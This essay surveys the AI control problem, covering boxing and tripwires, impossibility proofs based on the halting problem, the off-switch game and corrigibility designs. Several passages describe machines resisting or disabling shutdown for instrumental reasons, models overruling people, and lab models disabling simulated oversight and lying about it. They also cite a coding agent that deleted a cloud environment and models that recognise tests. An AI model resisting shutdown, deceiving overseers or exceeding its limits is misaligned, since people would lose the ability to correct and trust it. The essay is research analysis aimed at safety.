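# Whether advanced autonomous AI with physical capabilities can be controlled in principle

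## What solving the control problem would mean

The control problem is how to keep an AI system that is more capable than its makers within limits that people set and can later revise. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about versions of it decades before anyone could build such a system. Discussion usually concerns superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and many writers picture it as software in a data centre. The problem becomes harder if the system can also run robots, vehicles, weapons and factories. The question is then whether any method could keep it under control, even if its designers had all the skill and time they wanted.

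The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Others find such a scenario implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Experts also disagree partly because they mean different things by "control", so a proof that one kind of control is unattainable can be mistaken for a proof that every kind is.

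### Bostrom's problem and the economist's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He based his account on the principal-agent problem, familiar from economics, which arises when one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has different goals and better information. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, gives an example in a summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A buyer with no time to look at houses hires an agent to do it. The agent wants the fee and will never have to live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained. Shareholders have the same problem with company managers. They pay managers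 partly in shares to bring their interests closer together, and they set up oversight to catch problems that remain.

An AI project involves two principal-agent problems. The sponsors have to get the engineers to serve them, which is an ordinary problem, and the engineers have to get the machine to serve them, which Bostrom calls the control problem. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher adds that the burden of control falls on whoever builds the precursor to a superintelligence. The usual remedies for principal-agent problems are poorly suited to machines. Shares motivate agents who want money, and an audit works only if the auditor can understand what the agent did.

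According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the book *Superintelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions, whatever their values, and that AI systems could keep the peace under the same institutions. That may be right for a population of roughly equal machines. But law restrains neighbours partly because none of them is stronger than everyone else combined, and a superintelligence with its own robots might be.

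Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the goals it pursues. Capability control includes boxing (cutting the system off from the world), stunting (giving it slow hardware, little memory or narrow data) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown when the system crosses a set limit). It also includes incentives. In one scheme Bostrom describes, an AI's only final goal is to collect secret strings of numbers, which people create in advance and hand over one at a time for good behaviour. The first string gives the AI 99 percent of its highest possible score, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Everything after the next string is therefore worth only one percent of what the AI can still gain. If cheating always carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, and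 cooperation less than 1 percent, the AI does better by cooperating, however much it might gain later by cheating.

Bostrom doubted the scheme because the AI might come to distrust the people who control it, or fear that others would replace them, and take precautions that endanger everyone. People might also be unable to tell whether its work was benefiting them. He thought that methods of either kind must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it might have a decisive advantage. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* add that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, because carefully boxing one AI does not stop someone else from building an unboxed one.

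### Three standards of control

The strictest solution to the control problem would be a proof that harm cannot occur under stated assumptions. This requires a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof, and the guarantee applies only while the assumptions hold.

A looser standard is control reliable enough to live with. People live with airliners and power stations that occasionally fail, and they care how often this happens, how bad it is and whether they can recover. The remaining standard is that people keep their influence over society as a whole, which they could lose without any machine disobeying anyone. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this outcome "gradual disempowerment", in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them there, with no sudden takeover.

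In a hypothetical case, a company hands its warehouses to one AI system that directs several thousand robots. Engineers fit every robot with a separate speed limiter and prove that, as long as the sensors work, no robot can run into a person fast enough to injure them. The company has a guarantee against that one kind of harm, but its control over the AI may still be unacceptably poor. The AI might send insulin to the wrong hospitals every week, or keep finding reasons to postpone a shutdown that the night manager ordered.

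Suppose instead that nobody can prove anything about the neural network that plans the fleet's routes, but over ten years the fleet injures fewer people than forklift drivers used to and stops whenever staff tell it to. Most people would call that fleet controlled, even without a proof.

Suppose every port, farm and factory ran the same way, with each fleet safe and obedient to its owner. Warehouse workers could no longer put pressure on employers by striking, because nobody would need their labor. Wages would make up a shrinking part of national income, and a government funded by taxes on machines would have less reason to listen to the people who once paid. Most people might lose their say in how society is run, even though every fleet was under control. It is an open question whether this would happen, but making machines obedient does not rule it out.

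Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, noticed that the literature on losing control seldom explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, and nobody controls a lottery by winning it once. On their account, being in control takes four things:

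- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough strength and range of response to cope with whatever the surroundings throw up, which cyberneticians call requisite variety;
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

(The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has AI systems in particular in mind, lists five properties instead.)

This definition focuses on the people around the machine rather than the machine itself. Humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause that loss. Chin and colleagues describe how a coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Control also belongs to a particular party at a particular level, so a government may strengthen its own control while weakening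 its citizens', and one AI failure may make several parties lose control at once. In their view, nobody has total control or needs it, just as a shepherd whose dog does the herding does not need to command each sheep. They recommend aiming for systems whose failures die down and leave someone able to set new goals.

That fits the second and third standards but not the first. It also leaves open how much reliability is enough, because Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide. This is harmless when a failure means a missed train. But if a failure could kill everyone, no one could correct the estimate afterward, and the required level of reliability is what people disagree about.

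### Possible in what sense

"In principle" is also ambiguous. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature and the available matter and energy allow it. It may still be impossible given how people and states behave. Chin and colleagues similarly contrast physics, which rules out faster-than-light travel for everyone, with politics and economics, where what people can achieve depends on who they are, what resources they have and what earlier choices have closed off.

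A solution in principle is a method that could work given enough skill and effort, whether or not anyone has it or would pay for it. Whether such a method exists depends on logic and physics, not on how people behave. The claim that control is impossible without large changes in people or society is about behaviour. Someone who makes it can accept that a safe design exists but argue that firms in a race will not use it or that governments will never agree to require it. Evidence about institutions might refute that argument, but a theorem about machines would not. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist made much the same complaint, that other commenters kept writing "we" when politics always includes a "them" with different values and incomplete information.

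A solution may be possible in all these senses and still never be found. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that we have reason to expect to solve from those that we do not. He places electric car batteries in the first group. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on a charge and nobody knew how to build one that could travel 600, but it was still sensible to plan charging stations on the assumption that somebody would. He places fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous in the second group. Time travel may not break any law of physics, but no existing line of work leads to it, so it would be odd to start building enclosures for the animal. Agar notes that a rational expectation of a solution does not logically guarantee one.

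He groups the control problem with engineering problems such as batteries. Chess is easy for computers but making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard, so he expected machines to learn to act in the world slowly and clumsily. In his view, people would notice if a clumsy machine had a bad goal, and its programmers would correct it and try again. By the time machines acted skilfully, they would have been through something like an upbringing. He also expected other AI systems to keep any occasional rogue system in check.

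The distinction is useful, but I would not put control so firmly with the batteries.

Engineers had watched battery range rise for years, but control has no comparable measure. Agar also assumed that programmers could rewrite "any offending lines of code". But the behaviour of current systems comes from training, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can neither fully predict nor fully control. Testing reveals a bad goal only if the system behaves the same under test as in use, and models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. In Agar's favour, the troubling behaviour that researchers have provoked in laboratories has so far mostly failed in basic ways or been detected.

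### What physical capabilities add

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI, which can be purely software, from robots, which exert physical force through actuators such as grippers or wheels. A chatbot can hurt someone only through a person or another machine, whereas a driverless lorry can do so directly. The distinction is not sharp, since the Stuxnet worm, which was ordinary malicious software, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by taking over the plant's control system. Physical boxing, which means removing robot arms and similar devices, is also not an option for an AI that needs them to do its job, such as one that moves parcels in a warehouse.

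Physical capabilities could also make an AI independent of human labour. In his review of Bostrom's book, Brian Clegg thought it paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. This is a serious objection for software in a data centre, because people run the turbines, replace the chips and mend the cooling, and a system that got rid of them would soon stop. The objection weakens as machines take over these jobs, and it fails if machines can do them all, including building and repairing one another. Dependence on human labour also gives ordinary people some power over the machines' owners, so ending that dependence would matter even if every machine obeyed.

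### Where AI stands in late 2026

Software is well ahead of robots. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, could finish programming tasks that take a human professional about half an hour, with 80 percent success. The length of the tasks they could finish had been doubling roughly every seven months, and at that rate would reach several hours by 2027. As of December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The February judgement that AI could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control is therefore based on older systems.

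The same report describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In 2026 several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and took part in real cyberattacks, so the evidence no longer comes only from laboratories.

Robotics had advanced less by February. The best models for controlling robots could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" through a series of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room. They still failed when they met oddly shaped objects or unexpected events, and most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful housework. Narrower machines are already used in warehouses, on roads and in operating theatres. In Libya and Ukraine, according to reports that Chin and colleagues cite, armed forces have also used autonomous weapons, which select and attack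 targets without further human action once activated.

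## The proof that no program can check every machine for harm

The most direct way to guarantee that an AI system never causes harm would be to build a checker, a program that reads another program before that program runs and reports whether it will ever hurt anyone. No checker can be right about every program. The short proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

### The halting problem

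Some programs stop, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upward in search of the largest whole number. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a halting checker were always right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it enters an endless loop, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops at once. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no halting checker can always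 be right.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. (The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021.) They began with the most favourable case, in which people have managed to define harm precisely enough for a program to test for it. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The argument then runs as follows:

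1. Take any program and any input for it. The program has no access to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one on that input and then, if the run ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if the old one halts, and harms nobody if the old one runs forever.
4. Give the new program to a perfect harm-checker. Its verdict would also reveal whether the old program halts.

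The old program could be any program at all, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof applies even to machines that are not intelligent. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example only a few lines long. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and searches past four billion billion have found no counterexample, so nobody can certify the program, even though anyone can read its code and see exactly what it does.

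Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes the result to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. No program can test for such a property in every case. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this also rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent. They concede that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, confident that opening an app on a phone will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but computability theory cannot settle whether it would.

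### Yampolskiy's wider case

A checker is only one means of control. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the others fail too, because controlling a machine requires solving several smaller problems that have no complete solution. People would have to predict what the machine will do, but anyone who could predict a superintelligence's every decision could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. They would have to understand its explanations, but for some decisions no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to a person. They would also have to verify its software, but nobody can test complex software exhaustively. A proof of correctness may also leave out something that matters, as the computer scientist Donald Knuth acknowledged when he warned readers that he had only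 proved some code correct, not tried it.

These limits apply to complete prediction, explanation and verification. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance, and that they can fully verify something as simple as a program for noughts and crosses. Safety often depends on predicting what a machine cannot do, which is easier than predicting what it will choose. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that the grandmaster's bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Yampolskiy would answer that partial safety is worthless when the danger is extinction. On that view only a guarantee is acceptable, but most people would see a great difference between a risk of one in two and one in a million.

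He also argues that people lose something however they divide authority with a machine. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym, having calculated that a workout would be beneficial. Explicit control is dangerous because the car obeys literally, and delegated control leaves the passenger no decisions. Yampolskiy regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

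Roman Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no machine can obey every order literally. If a machine is ordered to disobey, it disobeys whether it follows the order or not. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic, contains the best reply, which is that the proof needs degenerate, self-referential orders and would apply just as well to people, including a person's attempts at self-control. A sergeant could give a recruit the same order, and this would not show that armies are uncontrollable.

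The car example is a better argument, but it proves less than Yampolskiy concludes if control means keeping a machine within limits that people set and can revise. A lift will not move with its doors open, whatever button the passenger presses, but it is still under human control because people chose that rule and can change it. The same is true of a car that takes twenty seconds to reach the shoulder, but not of a car bound for the gym if the passenger cannot cancel the trip. The worry is strongest where a machine understands the consequences so much better than people do that they no longer have any basis for revising its limits.

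Yampolskiy has also compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises of this argument from his interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. The premises are that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, that guaranteeing control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that there is no second chance after extinction.

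The comparison overstates the case, because conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law of nature forbids software without bugs. Lasting safety also doesn't require zero risk. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 percent, and over longer periods it approaches zero. But if the risk starts at 1 percent a year and steadily halves every ten years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 86 percent. Whether the risk would fall like that is an empirical question, and Yampolskiy has some reason to doubt it, since the systems would keep changing.

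### Machines that people choose to build

The theorem about harm-checkers covers all possible programs, but nobody needs to run them all. Yampolskiy acknowledges this and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thought people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence from outer space but noted that engineers get to design their own. Yampolskiy replies that few researchers work on safety. A leading machine-learning conference drew about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimates at most a 9 percent chance that the first general AI would come from people who had designed it for safety. If it came from anyone else, the world would have to deal with an arbitrary program.

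This argument is about people, and it is loose, because engineers who ignore safety research still do not pick programs at random. But Russell's point is also weaker for today's AI than for hand-written software, because developers shape the AI's behaviour through training rather than writing it directly.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, take in the state of the world through powerful sensors and perform at least one harmful operation. They concede that formal verification, which proves properties of restricted kinds of program, works for tasks such as train scheduling, but they think a machine with those restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. But the ability to run any program does not give a machine the ability to take any physical action. A laptop can run any program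 that fits in its memory, but it cannot open a safe without a network connection or robot arm. Engineers can limit the commands that reach a robot's motors without restricting its computing, and they have proved limits of this kind for particular robots.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but propose building systems from a small set of components that provably have the right properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee.

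Halting is the property that matters most to them. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs and check every output, but this quickly becomes unmanageable as *L* grows. Their alternative, which needs less computation, is to have a second program, the judge, examine each output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts.

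AI agents break this arrangement because they run a network in a loop, and a loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every agent to stop, for example with a counter that shuts it down after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function, a numerical measure of what it should pursue, with a penalty for running that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the sounder idea, because a utility function stops a machine only if the machine pursues it, and that is what they set out to guarantee.

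They acknowledge that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is misaligned but does not make the system safe, and they simply assume that somebody can supply the judge. For machines with physical capabilities, this is a large assumption. A judge can easily tell whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but to tell whether a command to a crane will injure someone, it has to predict where people will be standing when the load comes down. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a lorry at speed or an aircraft in flight may have no command that is certain to be harmless.

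### Finite memory and machines that rewrite themselves

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* possible states. If it runs by fixed rules and receives no new input, after that many steps it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself from then on. Watching it for 2^*m* steps would therefore show whether it ever does harm. This is impractical, because a memory of 40 bytes allows more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

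If a program may run for only an hour, engineers can check it by first running it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this. For any faster checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and otherwise does nothing. He tried eight checkers against programs of this kind, and only the one that simulated the full time allowance was ever right. An hour-long test may be practical for software that only computes, but a robot's program responds to whatever its sensors pick up, and the test covers only the situations that the simulation supplies.

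*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is a direct reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite machine could in principle be checked, though the worst cases might take impossibly long. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, shows that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. He concludes that nobody can certify an AI system across every hardware configuration it might run on. An engineer checking one machine could ignore this limit unless the machine changes itself, so his argument depends mostly on his other main result.

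That result concerns rules by which systems rewrite themselves. If a rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no program can tell for every system whether it will stay safe after the next rewrite. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing what it computes, can have a lasting safety certificate.

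The inference depends heavily on his definition of general AI, which includes the ability to rewrite itself without restriction. He grants that the theorem may no longer apply if designers permit only a small set of modifications, though this would limit the machine's self-improvement. For example, a machine that replaced itself only with programs containing no instruction to open the safe could keep changing forever without opening it.

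*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) describes perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI as mathematically unattainable. The argument rests on the halting problem and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. These results do not imply that "this machine never opens the safe" is one of those statements for a machine people would want to build.

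Their remedy is a population of AI agents with different goals that keep one another in check. To test it, they had language models argue through ten ethical debates. Openly available models changed their positions more often than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily chatbots change their opinions, but it has little bearing on whether one machine could physically restrain another.

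### What a cautious checker gives up

Even if these objections are right, no checker can sort every program correctly, so one that never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues would count that as a failure, because their definition of containment requires letting every harmless program run. People who mainly want to avoid harm might accept such a checker, and some already do. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a tool that admits extensions to an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

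The theorem does not show how much would be lost by relying on such a checker. Pérez-Acle proved that every checker of this kind fails to certify some harmless program of about the checker's own length, but the program in his proof is useless. It searches for a certificate that it is harmless and would open the safe if it found one, so it never finds one and never does anything.

His simulations are more informative. The crudest rule rejects any machine that contains the forbidden operation. In tests on very small model machines, it accepted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A more refined rule would do better. He also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, while watching for 128 steps missed none that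 he could identify. Hard cases are therefore rare among random programs, though anyone who knows how a checker works can write them deliberately.

A system more capable than its makers might well know how the checker works. It could not use that knowledge to get a harmful program approved if the checker approves only what it can prove, and what it proves rules out harm. It could use it to get one past a trained classifier, which is faster but must sometimes make mistakes or give no verdict.

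A larger drawback may be that the checker makes the machine less useful. A checker can most easily prove things about acts specified in advance, such as opening a valve or exceeding a speed. Harm is harder to specify for a machine that performs surgery, because the same cut can save one patient and kill another. A checker that approved only the actions it could prove safe might reject much of the work the machine was built to do, which would give its owners a reason to switch the checker off.

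## A machine that accepts its off switch

A checker has to judge a machine's actions before they happen. People could manage with a much less reliable checker if they could always stop the machine once something went wrong. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turning off the power works only if the machine doesn't interfere with the switch. A robot that can lock doors or run its own generator has more ways to interfere than a program running on a server someone else controls.

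### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

A machine can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, worth 10 points, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 9.5 points. If it first disables the switch, and the effort takes 0.1 points off its score, it can expect 9.9. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same arithmetic applies to almost any goal that takes time to reach, which is why the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described self-preservation in 2008 as an instrumental goal, one useful as a means to other goals.

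Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes. Avoiding shutdown would then help it fetch the coffee but conflict with its other goals, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one matters. He is right that the argument does not cover every machine, but it does cover those whose goals leave out something people care about, and it is easy to leave something out when specifying goals.

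A theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the worry to machines that learn their goals. Many different goals fit the same training record, and the theorem treats them all as equally likely. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the machine could keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient machine that pursued this second goal would stay on. If there are many such states, most of the possible goals favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. That seems right about today's models, which do generalise from their training, but only tests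 can show how well they generalise to shutdown.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) looked for a goal that would give a machine a reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that person, but it is unsure what the number is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off has a utility of 0.

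Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out a garage. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the owner would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 10 percent chance that the boxes hold something precious, in which case clearing them out is worth -20. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. The robot does better by waiting for the decision of an owner who never errs, which yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the owner allows the action in the good case and vetoes it in the bad one.

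Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. A good clear-out then goes ahead with probability 1 - *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields 9(1 - *e*) - 2*e* = 9 - 11*e*. This is better than 7 only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

The robot also has less to gain from waiting as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Error rate above which acting is better |
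|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Once the robot is certain whether an action would serve its owner, it gains nothing by waiting for the owner's decision, and it expects to do worse by waiting if the owner might make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the machine believes, waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than its best alternative. If *U* is the action's value to the person, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities: E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), the good that permission would allow, and E[-*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0), the harm that a veto would prevent. In the garage these are 9 and 2, so the gain is 2. The gain exists only because the owner's decision carries information about *U*. If lightning hit the switch at random, the value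 of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Russell built a general approach to AI, often called assistance, on this idea. The machine aims to satisfy people's preferences, starts out uncertain about them and treats what people do, including reaching for the switch, as evidence of what they prefer. It has no aims of its own to protect, so, as the economist Joshua Gans has remarked, the game removes the conflict of interest by assumption.

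### Human error and machines that stop asking

A fixed error rate may overstate human error, because people tend to make their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this by setting the chance of permission at 1/(1 + exp(-*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 5, the garage's owner wrongly refuses about 12 percent of good clear-outs but permits fewer than 2 percent of bad ones, and waiting is still worth about 7.9. But the assumption that people err less when more is at stake is least safe for a superintelligence, because people may find its most consequential plans the hardest to understand.

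*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of error can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to a human. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between -10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob should book without asking. Alice might mislead Rob because the communication channel is noisy, because she is bargaining or because she is deceiving herself. Wanting to learn does not guarantee deference either, since Rob could listen to Alice's answer and book the hotel anyway.

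One reply is that a machine should sometimes overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. Neth accepts that overruling can be reasonable if the machine starts with reasonable beliefs. But if its starting beliefs are strange, it will overrule people for strange reasons. Specifying the right beliefs is presumably as hard as specifying the right goal, which Russell's approach was supposed to make unnecessary. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and slightly unsure that it would hear people correctly, it would go ahead without asking.

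Uncertainty is still necessary, though it is not enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Designers cannot add unlimited uncertainty, because a machine with no idea what people want cannot identify actions worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the machine has more actions to choose from.

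The machine may also lose its uncertainty. A household robot that has watched its owner for years may reach the bottom rows of the table, where even a small chance of human error makes asking not worthwhile. If it can learn about people in other ways, it may even disable the switch first, study them and then decide, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Even a machine that knows exactly what people value can still need a switch, because it may lack some fact that they have, such as that a child is sleeping in the garage. A machine can also be certain about what people want and be wrong.

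### Obedience that does not depend on doubt

Other researchers want a machine to accept correction whatever it believes about people's judgement. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called such a machine corrigible. It tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and keeps their means of correction working. Soares and his colleagues tried to achieve this by adjusting a machine's goal, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

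Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even if they must give up something they value to do so. This is because an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes will nearly always prefer either a longer or a shorter life. Only an exact tie would make it neutral, and any small change would break the tie.

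Thornley's solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents that do not rank lives of different lengths against each other. Suppose such an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. If it allows this, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping after the first period, having made 1 paperclip, and a 10 percent chance of stopping after the second, having made 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in either case but the odds reverse, so it has a 10 percent chance of stopping after the first period with none and a 90 percent chance of stopping after the second with 2. An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than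 0 in the shorter life and 3 rather than 2 in the longer one, so it does not resist.

The design's great attraction is that it works even though the agent's goal is bad. It works only if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case. He admits exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down. Success in resisting might also be evidence that the agent is powerful and can expect to make more paperclips. This can make the agent favor resisting, though he argues that it would then put very little effort into it.

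*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) tests the training method on small agents that collect coins in grids of at most 25 squares. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown. The agents earn less reward if they repeatedly choose the same length of life, and they cannot remember their earlier choices, so they do best by choosing a length at random. On grids they had not seen in training, they scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for neutrality between lengths and for collecting the coins available in the length they chose. A language model that picked from written options scored 0.96 and 1.0 on the two measures.

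Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. It may ignore the delay button half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in a longer run. Thornley replies that his agents can still invest, because they will forgo $1 now for $3 later if they might still be running by then. But they will not give anything up to keep running. This could be expensive if the agent is a robot. If wrecking it counts as shutting it down, it has no reason to step out of the way of a lorry unless its designers give it one, for instance by making it care about the cost of repairs.

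Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards obedience directly. His agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The safety objectives are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for violating one. In a single round, the agent provably always waits for approval, no matter how certain it is or how often the person makes mistakes. If it has learned the objectives slightly wrong, the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the learning error.

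The guarantee for repeated rounds is much weaker. It requires the penalty for a violation now to exceed anything the agent could gain later, which depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. Nayebi's inequalities make the smallest safety margin less than the fourth objective's weight, but the allowance for later gains is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 - γ). The margin can therefore exceed the allowance only if γ is below 1/9. One factor in the bound on violations then exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the learning errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. This makes the theorem inadequate for an agent that runs a factory for years.

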